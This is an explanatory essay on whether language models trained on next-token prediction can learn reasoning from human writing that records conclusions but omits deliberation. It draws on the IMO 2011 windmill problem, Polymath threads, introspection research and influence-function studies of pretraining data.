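# Learning to reason from human text that records conclusions and leaves out the thinking

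## What the question is, and how language models learn from text

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of that text is human writing, which mostly records the results of thought, such as a proof without the failed attempts or a verdict without the hesitation. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn general ways of reasoning from such text, or only the conclusions and polished steps that authors chose to print.

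A problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, illustrates the difference. Take a finite set of points in a plane, no three of them on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise about it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Contestants had to prove that, with a suitable starting point and starting line, every point serves as the pivot infinitely often. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved this "windmill" problem, although the solution printed in the paper takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge.

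The solution starts with a line that passes through one point and leaves about half of the others on each side. Any other point also has a halving line through it, and the turning line eventually becomes parallel to that line. Two parallel lines that split the points in the same way must be the same line, so the turning line then passes through that point too. This holds for any point, so the line reaches every point again and again. The argument depends on the number of points on each side of the turning line staying constant, which the printed version leaves out. The number stays constant because, at each change of pivot, the old pivot moves to the side the new one came from.

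A public comment thread also records how people found this argument. The mathematician Terence Tao opened the thread on 19 July 2011, in *Minipolymath3 project* (2011), and invited anyone to work on the problem there. Within ten minutes a participant proposed stripping away the outermost ring of points (the convex hull) and working inwards, which never led to a proof. Another misread the line as a half-line and gave four points that seemed to refute the claim. Others tried induction, drawing graphs of the permitted moves, and translating the problem into projective geometry. After 27 minutes somebody remarked that a line can always split the points about evenly, and someone replied, "That is surely true. How could this help us?" Twenty minutes later someone else noticed that the count on each side stays constant. A participant put the two remarks together 74 minutes after the start, and six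 months later another reader found gaps in the argument and filled them.

In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) counted 174 comments from 27 people and classed a third as examples, a fifth as conjectures and only 14 percent as proof. A later analysis, *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018), gives the number of comments as 147.

What the thread has and the printed solution lacks is deliberation: the thinking that led to a text, including abandoned attempts, checks and changes of plan. Xiang and colleagues write the difference as a chain,

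q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s are the printed steps, a is the answer, and the z are latent thoughts, the unwritten reasoning that came before any of the printed steps. For easy problems the z hardly matter. A textbook solution in school algebra shows more or less how one finds the solution, and a reader who copies the procedure will get there. The windmill solution is different, since it opens with the halving line, and nobody can see the point of the halving line without already knowing how the proof ends.

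Xiang and colleagues add that the web has little or no discussion of why the convex-hull approach fails. Tao's thread is an exception, and it may well be in the training data of a model trained on the public web. So the question concerns text in which deliberation is rare but not absent.

### How a language model learns

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Next-token prediction means training the network to give high probability to the token that actually follows. The measure of failure is the loss, the average over all T predicted tokens of minus the logarithm of that probability:

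loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

Suppose a model is training on the windmill solution and has reached the words "splits the points in the plane into roughly". The next word is "equal", and the loss depends on how probable the model made it. The same calculation applies to every token, whether it carries the key idea or is a comma. The loss has no term for the hour of failed attempts, because the text contains no tokens for them. But any internal computation that makes "equal" more probable will lower the loss. The dispute is over whether those computations come to include something like the missing deliberation.

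The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training repeatedly changes each of them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The smallest model in *It's All Training* (2026), a study of machine-written training text, has 56 million parameters, and many widely used models have thousands of times as many. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as parameters and training tokens increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

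One run of the network is a forward pass. It yields one token and allows a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. This limit matters for reasoning. Xiang and colleagues give the example of

(x² − 1)(x + 1) / (x³ − x) − 1/x, evaluated at x = π.

The denominator of the fraction is x(x² − 1), so the fraction reduces to (x + 1)/x, and subtracting 1/x leaves 1 whatever the value of x. Xiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude, strong models at the time, never gave the right answer when they answered directly, but did much better when told to think step by step. The steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a model that writes more before answering can do more computation.

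A chain of thought can still be as tidy as a textbook. The algebra above, for example, goes from question to answer without a wrong turn. A reasoning trace is a full written record of work on a problem, including errors and corrections, so it is closer to Tao's thread.

Developers usually train a model in stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific papers and code. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, programming and question answering, and a shorter stage after that used long documents. In all three stages the model learns to predict the next token, and the result is called a base model.

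The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) explain in *Position* that only the response tokens count towards the loss. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then train the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model tries problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At this stage, the model no longer has to match text that someone else wrote.

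The order is a convention that developers don't always follow. *It's All Training* describes models trained in a single stage of next-token prediction on machine-written text that already includes questions, reasoning and answers.

### Three meanings of reasoning "beyond the conclusions"

A model could go beyond the conclusions in its training text in at least three ways.

A language model could reach new conclusions by using methods shown in its training text. A model trained on the windmill proof might use a halving line and a constant count to solve a problem nobody had set before. Rothschild makes a good case that language models do at least this much. On Rothschild's account, a model merely copies only when the prompt and reply occur in the training data as one sequence, and the world contains far too little text for that to explain ordinary use. One of Rothschild's examples is the question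 of what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this ability under tighter control. They trained small networks (100 million parameters each) on artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations, with every step written out. After pretraining alone, and with 128 attempts at each problem, the networks still solved some problems of 11 to 14 operations but almost none of 15 to 20. They call this extension to longer problems "depth". "Breadth" is the ability to do the same calculation when the story changes, say from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Both count as reaching new conclusions by displayed methods, because the training text included every kind of step.

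A more demanding possibility is that the model recovers methods that the text implies but does not show. It would learn from finished proofs alone to do what the people in Tao's thread did: try four points before a hundred, suspect a misreading when a counterexample comes too easily, drop the convex hull when it leads nowhere, and ask which quantities stay constant. The kind of depth that Zhang and colleagues measured is not evidence for this, because a network can extend a procedure from ten operations to fourteen without ever giving up a bad approach. To show recovery, an experimenter would need training text with little or no such behaviour, since otherwise the model could have learned it from examples.

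The model could also find methods that no author used. This is hard to establish, because a technique that looks new may be one that mathematicians have tried in their notebooks or use without writing it down. Even a new method would not show that the model had recovered the old ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself, so its discoveries did not depend on inferring how people think. A model could likewise recover the working habits of good mathematicians without ever adding to them.

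### Why the success of current systems does not settle it

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, so some training process produces strong reasoning. It is much harder to tell which part of the process is responsible, because developers combine human text, machine-written reasoning and reinforcement learning in a single system, and any of the three could have supplied a given ability.

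Model-written text is mixed with human text early in training. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, according to Ettinger and colleagues, about 58 percent of the tokens come from sources labelled synthetic, and about 8 percent are thinking traces written by other models. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The Olmo team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write one set of traces specifically to teach skills such as backtracking, evaluation and goal management. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) puts the synthetic share of that model's mid-training data at about 80 percent. Pretraining data may not be purely human either. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists reasoning and synthetic data among the ingredients of an 8.2-trillion-token pretraining corpus.

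A base model has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it may have trained on billions of tokens of explicit deliberation, some of it generated by models that had both. If a base model backtracks, that is therefore only weak evidence that it inferred backtracking from finished proofs.

The effect of reinforcement learning is also hard to isolate, because it depends on the model's earlier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a case in which the same recipe brought strong gains on Qwen models and failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, which was dense with reasoning for Qwen but not for Llama. If that is right, some of what models seem to discover by trial and error began as examples in their training data. Zhang and colleagues used artificial problems because, they argue, the contents of the large web corpora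 are unknown, so outsiders can't tell which basic skills a base model already has.

A base model's failures are also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues point out that its training favours plausible text, which need not be correct. Good textbooks, for example, print wrong answers to explain them. A model that gives a wrong answer may be continuing a page like this, in which case the error is weak evidence about whether it could have found the right one.

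One remedy is to remove part of the training data and train again. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without the thinking traces and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average mathematics score was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. So the added data helps, but the researchers removed both kinds at once, and both runs still included machine-written mathematics.

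Another option is to use text from before language models existed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model of 13 billion parameters whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Before any fine-tuning, such a model has learned nothing from another model's reasoning traces. But Luo and colleagues had less than a hundredth of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, so if their model cannot solve a hard problem, the cause could be the deliberation missing from the text or simply too little text.

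## Why writing leaves out the thinking behind it

Writers leave out their thinking for several reasons, and some of the gaps would be easier to fill than others. A mathematician who remembers a failed attempt could include it in a paper if convention allowed, but no one can write down a step they never noticed taking.

### Dead ends and the customs of publication

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a 1964 BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" that led to the work, not because scientists make up data. A standard biology paper presents its results as if the scientist had gathered them without any expectations, and leaves their interpretation to the discussion section. But scientists start with a hypothesis, often little more than a guess, and use it to decide which experiments to run and which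 observations are relevant. The format has no place for that guess or for earlier ones that failed. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first. He admitted to some exaggeration and offered his argument as a hypothesis for later speakers to test.

In *Why science needs to talk about failure*, the science writer Philip Ball returns to Medawar's question and blames incentives. He argues that breakthroughs often come from experiments that went wrong, but that research culture rewards only success.

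Mathematicians have much the same custom. Martin and Pease describe it using the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between what people do in front of the public and how they prepare backstage. Textbooks and journal articles are the front of mathematics, and the conversations and rough workings stay at the back. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this made the subject impenetrable to students and caused experts to lose sight of the earlier versions of a theorem from which new concepts might grow. The custom is strong enough that organisers of open collaborations have to suspend it explicitly. When Tao opened the windmill thread, the instructions included a request for thoughts "even if (or especially if) they are only partially conclusive".

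Writers cut some of their thinking before any editor or reader is involved. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) cite a 1972 creativity test in which people produced different ideas, and a different number of them, when they wrote than when they spoke. The experimenter, Silveira, linked writing to evaluating and censoring ideas.

### What readers already know

Writers also skip what the reader can supply. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) reproduces a lemma from algebra whose entire proof is "This is immediate from the definitions." A number is algebraic over a number system F if it solves a polynomial equation with coefficients in F that are not all zero. The lemma says that if a number system E contains F, any number algebraic over F is also algebraic over E. The missing argument is that the coefficients in F are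 also in E, so the same equation works. For instance, the square root of 2 is algebraic over the rational numbers because it solves x² − 2 = 0. The coefficients of that equation are also real numbers, so the square root of 2 is algebraic over the real numbers too.

A trained reader can fill in omitted definitions in seconds. A language model may be able to do so too, because many other texts spell them out. Leaving out a dead end is more serious, because it may not be recorded anywhere else.

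Ishibashi and colleagues go further and treat every text as the result of hidden thought. Their other example is the legal opinion, in which a judge states conclusions concisely after recalling precedents and considering the ruling's social effects. They assume the hidden thought exists and have a model write it, but they did not measure how much thought lies behind any text.

Informal writing also assumes background knowledge. Martin and Pease studied MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, where answers are often short chains of inference that rely on facts the other participants should know. In one exchange, Derek Holt answered a question about subgroups with a construction that used an odd prime q. A reader asked why q had to be odd, and Holt replied that it didn't. Without that follow-up, later readers could easily have thought the condition was necessary.

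Other background knowledge may have no written form. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples is that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. An experienced problem-solver's feeling that something in the windmill problem ought to stay constant could well be tacit knowledge, in which case collecting more textbooks would not recover it.

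### The order of discovery and the order of proof

Medawar held that in experimental science discovery and proof are "totally separate acts of mind", but he made an exception for deduction. Someone who derives a theorem from Euclid's axioms discovers and proves it in the same process. This exception fits school algebra but not the windmill problem, where people found a purely deductive proof by other means.

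According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried the convex hull or tools from graph theory, and those who succeeded experimented with drawings and looked for patterns. The problem's author wrote on the UK IMO Register (2011) that a few British olympiad experts had also tried it and none had solved it. A contestant's report on the same site, *IMO 2011* (2011), mentions a "charity mark" for proving a trivial fact about the windmill, given because there were so few complete solutions.

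The comment thread shows how much reordering a short proof can hide. After 41 minutes, one participant had most of the printed argument except the fact that the number of points on each side stays constant, which someone else noticed six minutes later. After 73 minutes, another participant gave five points that seemed to refute it, with two on one side and one on the other before a change of pivot, and three on the same side afterwards. The full solution was posted a minute later, with this objection still unanswered. Another quarter of an hour passed before someone replied that the counterexample had ignored the points on the line itself. Just after the line leaves the old pivot, that pivot is on one side, and with this correction the count is three to one both times.

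After the solution was up, one person asked why the line had to start by halving the points. The printed solution doesn't include the reason other starting lines fail. Take a square with a point in the middle, and start with a line that touches the square only at a corner. The line makes a half turn without ever reaching the middle point. The answer was to think of the line as an arrow, with a left and a right. An arrow that starts at the edge can keep every other point on its right throughout the half turn, so no point has to change sides. An arrow that starts by halving the points comes back to the same place facing the other way. Each point that was on its left is then on its right, and a point can only change sides when the line touches it.

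Xiang and colleagues also write their chain, from the question q through the latent thoughts z to the printed steps s and the answer a, as a statement about probabilities:

p(s₁, …, s_n, a | q) ∝ ∫ p(s₁, …, s_n, a | z₁, …, z_K, q) · ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dz

The product on the right is the probability of one train of thought, in which each thought depends on the question and the thoughts before it. The factor in front is the probability of the whole printed solution, given that train of thought. The integral sums over every train of thought that might have led to the same solution. The steps and the answer share one factor because the author already knows the answer when writing the first line. An ordinary chain of thought has no z, and each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps.

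Xiang and colleagues claim that textbooks show the real process for algebraic computation, counting and basic geometry. Even these solutions can leave a choice unexplained. Their worked example simplifies a fraction before substituting the value of x, with no reason given for that order. But a pupil who has seen a few such exercises will try this first, so the written solution leaves out little searching.

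The claim was meant to explain a pattern in the models of the time. GPT-4o and Claude largely solved the three easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, but struggled with the two hardest. On HARP, another set of competition problems, models other than OpenAI's o1 series wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, as expected if they had learned from published text how long a solution should be. The o1 models did better, and in most comparisons their lead grew with difficulty. These results fit the claim, but they also fit other explanations, since hard problems take more steps and appear less often in training text.

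### Thinking that writers cannot report

Even authors who wanted to publish all their thinking would need to know how they had reached their conclusions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people generally know this.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. Each examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and explained the choice. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the stockings.

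An older experiment they describe is closer to mathematics. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone was stuck, Maier would brush past a cord and set it moving, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped.

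Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own thinking by guessing at plausible causes, much as an outsider would. If so, an author's honest account of how an idea arose can be wrong, and a model trained on such accounts would learn what people believe about thinking.

The stocking study supports less than readers often conclude from it. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that position may have made one pair look brighter or feel softer. A shopper who said "it's softer" would then have been wrong about the stockings but right about why they chose that pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify the target of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson say they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports.

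Ericsson and Simon gave the most detailed reply. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to. People who talk while working report those contents directly, but people who have to explain a choice later may have lost them and will fill the gap by inference. In the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked many of their questions too late, or asked about something that had never been in memory, such as why one group behaved differently from another. The stockings seem to be an example, since the preference for the right-hand side shows up only in the combined choices of many shoppers.

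Reports made during a task have a much better record of accuracy. Ericsson and Simon found only one study with a claimed mismatch between what people said while working and what they did. In that study, participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated their rule as they went. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the study in 1963 and traced the mismatch to lucky guesses and to rules that were ambiguous for the cards used. In their version, people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

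Even so, spoken reports have gaps, and the model predicts where. People do not report the intermediate stages of recognising something. They also report little of what long practice has made automatic, so the reports reveal least about an expert's most practised skills. When a task becomes very demanding, people tend to stop talking, so the reports may miss the hardest parts of a problem.

Written reports lose something too. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1970s experiment by Wilson in which people learned to sort items by a hidden rule and wrote the rule down, in about eight words on average. A week later, the writers sorted the items again using their own descriptions, and people who had never seen the task sorted them using the same descriptions. The writers' second sorting matched the newcomers' sorting more closely than it matched their own first one. The writers had left out something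 they knew at the time, and a week later they could not recall it. The loss was small, since all the sortings agreed fairly well.

Asking people to explain their thinking changes it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that simply thinking aloud did not affect performance but having to explain one's thoughts improved it. A textbook that explains each step therefore comes from a different activity than solving the problem, and possibly a better one.

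A recent test favours Ericsson and Simon on deliberate choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. These reports correlated with weights estimated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all of someone's choices were less accurate about that person's weights, so participants probably had some introspective access to them. Their reports of how they had combined the attributes matched their choices less closely. Weighing nine listed attributes is very different from finding a proof, but the result makes it hard to maintain that people generally can't report how they deliberate.

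Sometimes writers leave out an explanation because they don't have it yet. Martin and Pease quote the mathematician Michael Atiyah, who published a theorem in topology without understanding why the proof worked. The reason became clear years later, when a more general version made the theorem obvious.

### Text that does record deliberation

The windmill thread is one of a family of open collaborations called Polymath. The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first in 2009 to find an elementary proof of a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which can be pictured as noughts and crosses in many dimensions. The discussion produced a proof and ran to 800 comments. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) treats the numbered comments as a historical record of a group's reasoning. Gowers thought this might be the first full account of how anyone had solved a serious research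 problem, "complete with false starts, dead ends etc." If he was even roughly right, centuries of mathematical publishing had left almost no such accounts.

Smaller fragments of the thinking are easier to find. In 37 percent of the MathOverflow discussions that Martin and Pease sampled, someone acknowledged and corrected an error, often after an opening such as "I may be wrong but...". Language models are trained on this kind of text. Ishibashi and colleagues took their scientific texts from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages that includes forum posts.

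Revision histories show the order in which someone built a piece of work. *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that models are trained on finished stories and working code but not on the editing or debugging behind them. It describes an exception at Google, where researchers trained a model on the sequence of edits that programmers made. Starting from a blank file, the model produced a working skeleton and then added functions one at a time, as a programmer might. But an edit log records only edits, so if the programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the log shows only a gap. Laboratory notebooks and tutoring transcripts can fill some of these gaps, though most of these records stay private. The Visible Thoughts Project tried paying people to write the thoughts out.

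The share of a training corpus that is deliberation depends on what one counts, and people disagree about even a single thread. Martin and Pease judged that 24 percent of the windmill comments developed the final proof and that a third were examples. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* reports a nearly equal division among the same five types of comment, with examples at about 20 percent. *CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of collaborative research threads, classifies posts using four labels that could in principle be applied to a whole corpus: progress towards a result, the completed result, a fatal error, and the discovery of somebody else's fatal error. None of them quite fits a correct idea that leads nowhere, such as translating the windmill problem into projective geometry, although such dead ends are much of what printed proofs omit.

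MathOverflow had hosted about 40,000 conversations by 2013. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total 40 million tokens, or about one in 150,000 of the tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Including other forums would raise the share, perhaps by a lot. If the sample was typical, somebody acknowledges and corrects a mistake in nearly 15,000 of the MathOverflow conversations. A model whose training data included the site would therefore be trained on thousands of examples of deliberation, even though they would be a small share of its text.

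## Whether predicting text forces a model to infer the thinking

What an author thinks affects what they write, so a model that could infer the author's thinking would predict the next word better. This is a reason to expect a model trained on next-token prediction to infer some of the thinking that writers leave out. But the model is trained only on the finished text, and several lines of thought could have led to the same words.

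### The argument from prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The loss can therefore reward more ability than the writer had. His example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer could choose 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051. A language model works from left to right, so it gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With large primes, factoring is far harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to manage it.

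Yudkowsky extends this to ordinary writing. A model lowers its loss by predicting an author's mistakes, and knowing which mistakes someone will make is a different skill from making them. Many authors also spend hours or days on a text, while the model has one forward pass for each token. Yudkowsky credits a short version of the argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that text is a shadow of the processes that produce it, so learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes.

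The formula that Xiang and colleagues use for latent thoughts leads to the same conclusion. It sums over all the trains of thought behind a printed solution, and a perfect predictor would have to match that sum.

But the list of primes also shows a gap in the argument, because predicting a text well can require hard thinking without requiring the author's thinking. The author multiplied the primes, while the model would have to factor their product. A model that succeeded would be doing more mathematics than the author did, and of a different kind, but it would have learned nothing about why the author picked those primes.

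Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being a human, and several readers objected. One pointed out that the tasks people face aren't limited to human ability either, since people can always get better at them. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, in which prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, as chess or calculating the digits of pi would. This is enough to rebut the claim that a model trained on human text must stop at human ability, but it doesn't show what a real network learns during training.

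### Before the limit

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took up this last question in a reply. He agreed that, in the limit, a predictor would become much smarter than people and think in very unhuman ways. But no existing model was near that limit, and he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was weak evidence about models that fall far short of it.

Christiano's analogy was a version of rock paper scissors in which a player receives an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance, and the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to what it has learned.

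Christiano then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it. Suppose a model has to forecast how a news story ends. It could predict the ending directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending and use the conclusion they reach. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people wrote down. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them.

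Christiano thought each route would work better in some respects, because a model also picks up unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but expected copying human steps to work best for most economically useful tasks. Although a model would have little need to copy those steps in the limit, Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the balance between the two routes is an empirical question.

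When a text omits the deliberation behind it, a model that reasons mainly by copying written steps has nothing to copy. To recover the missing steps, it would have to work them out itself in order to predict the words that follow.

### Training on the finished product

In *Process vs. Product*, Steve Newman doubts that models infer the thinking behind the text they predict. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. Newman notes that schools teach "creative writing" rather than "stories" because pupils have to learn the process.

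Long multiplication is Newman's clearest case. Teachers teach children a procedure and have them practise it, rather than showing them a list of results such as 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 and waiting for them to spot the pattern. Newman gave GPT-4 this multiplication ten times, and it never got the right answer.

Finished text can still reveal parts of a process. A model trained only on correct products could learn that the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (here, 3 × 3 gives 9). It could also learn to estimate the leading digits from the rough size of the numbers. The middle digits are much harder to work out from answers alone, because they depend on many smaller products and the carries between them.

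Newman concluded that language models were a side track on the way to human-level intelligence. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI systems solve research problems in mathematics, but the diagnosis behind it was more accurate. Newman expected that developers would have to train models on the process of working through a task, or let them practise by trial and error, and developers have since done both. Newman also acknowledged that later models might talk themselves through complex problems step by step, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples, but was sceptical.

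Newman also overstates the case in saying that the model gets only finished products, because forum threads and edit histories record some of the work. It is harder to say what happens with the rest of the text, which has no direct record of the process.

### Different thinking behind the same words

Someone who writes "The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5,050" may have added the numbers one by one, used a formula, or copied the result from a book. They may also have paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, to get 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The sentence is the same in every case, so a model can predict it perfectly without favouring any of these explanations.

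More text helps only where the processes leave different traces. People who add one by one will sometimes be off by a single term, while people who use pairs might miscount the pairs and be off by 101. Polished text contains few errors, but a large collection of wrong answers would contain evidence about how people calculate, which is one reason to take Yudkowsky's point about errors seriously.

The same problem arises outside language. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave a model of orbital mechanics simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every law was wrong.

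Newton's law is short and generated all the data exactly, so it should have been relatively easy to recover. Human deliberation is much less regular. But authors often describe at least part of their reasoning, whereas orbits come with no explanation.

### How little the right answer saves

Even where the text does favour one hidden process, the reward for finding it may be small. Take a document of 1,000 tokens on which a model's loss averages 2 nats per token, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. The total is 2,000 nats. Suppose one token is the answer to a hard problem, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The saving from solving the problem, and so raising that probability to nearly 1, is

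ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats, and 6.9 / 2,000 ≈ 0.35%.

A model could reduce its total loss by more than this without working on the problem. If it matched the author's vocabulary and punctuation slightly better, and so cut the loss on every token by 0.01 nats, its total loss would fall by 10 nats.

Newman makes a similar point, that a harmless variation and a factual error can produce the same loss. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gives 10 percent of its probability to "city" after "capital" loses about 0.1 nats, and so does a model that gives 10 percent to "Rome" at the end.

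Most documents contain more than one piece of reasoning. Newman cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every 20 or 30 words. If a 1,000-token document has 600 words, that is 20 to 30 places. Suppose there are 30, and the model gives the right word a probability of one half at each. Becoming nearly certain at all 30 would lower the total loss by about 21 nats, or 1 percent.

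Despite these percentages, training still responds to hard answers. At each token, it raises the network's score for the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. A hard answer given a probability of 0.001 therefore gets a push about ten times as large as an easy word given 0.9. But the push only makes this answer more probable after this text, and memorising the answer achieves that just as well as solving the problem.

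Repetition favours a general method, because a method helps with every problem of its kind, while a memorised answer helps only when the same problem comes up again. Over trillions of tokens, the method could reduce prediction error far more, and gains of this sort make up more of the remaining possible improvement once a model has learned grammar and style. But training still has to reach the method through small adjustments, and a conclusion without its steps may do little to guide them.

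### Which documents a model's reasoning depends on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind particular answers. The exact way to do this would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That is out of the question for millions of documents, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

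influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The rightmost factor, ∇L, gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves in each direction, so the parameters move less in directions where a change would sharply raise the loss on other documents. The leftmost factor, ∇f, converts the movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

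Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple. The smaller model got two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one got linear equations, and both got questions about the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered those steps as well as the final answer. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against every question.

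They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answer there for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, however, they found the answer to at least one step elsewhere in the sample, in a document outside the top 500.

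The most influential documents often described the method. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 of the 20. One influential document was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the pretraining data overall.

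A document that helped the model answer one slope question also tended to help it answer slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, and so did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. However, some of the overlap in which documents helped with different reasoning questions seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

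Ruis and colleagues scored only a small sample of the pretraining data, so a rival explanation is that the models depend on rare documents the sample missed, including some that contain the answers. They think this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant and it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their method also covers only part of the network and leaves out the effect of the fine-tuning data.

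If their explanation is right, a language model can take a procedure from its training text and apply it to new numbers. This is evidence against the view that models only store conclusions. It is much weaker evidence for the argument from prediction, because the influential documents showed the procedure, as school mathematics usually does. The result fits Christiano's idea of copying useful steps at least as well as Yudkowsky's idea of inferring them.

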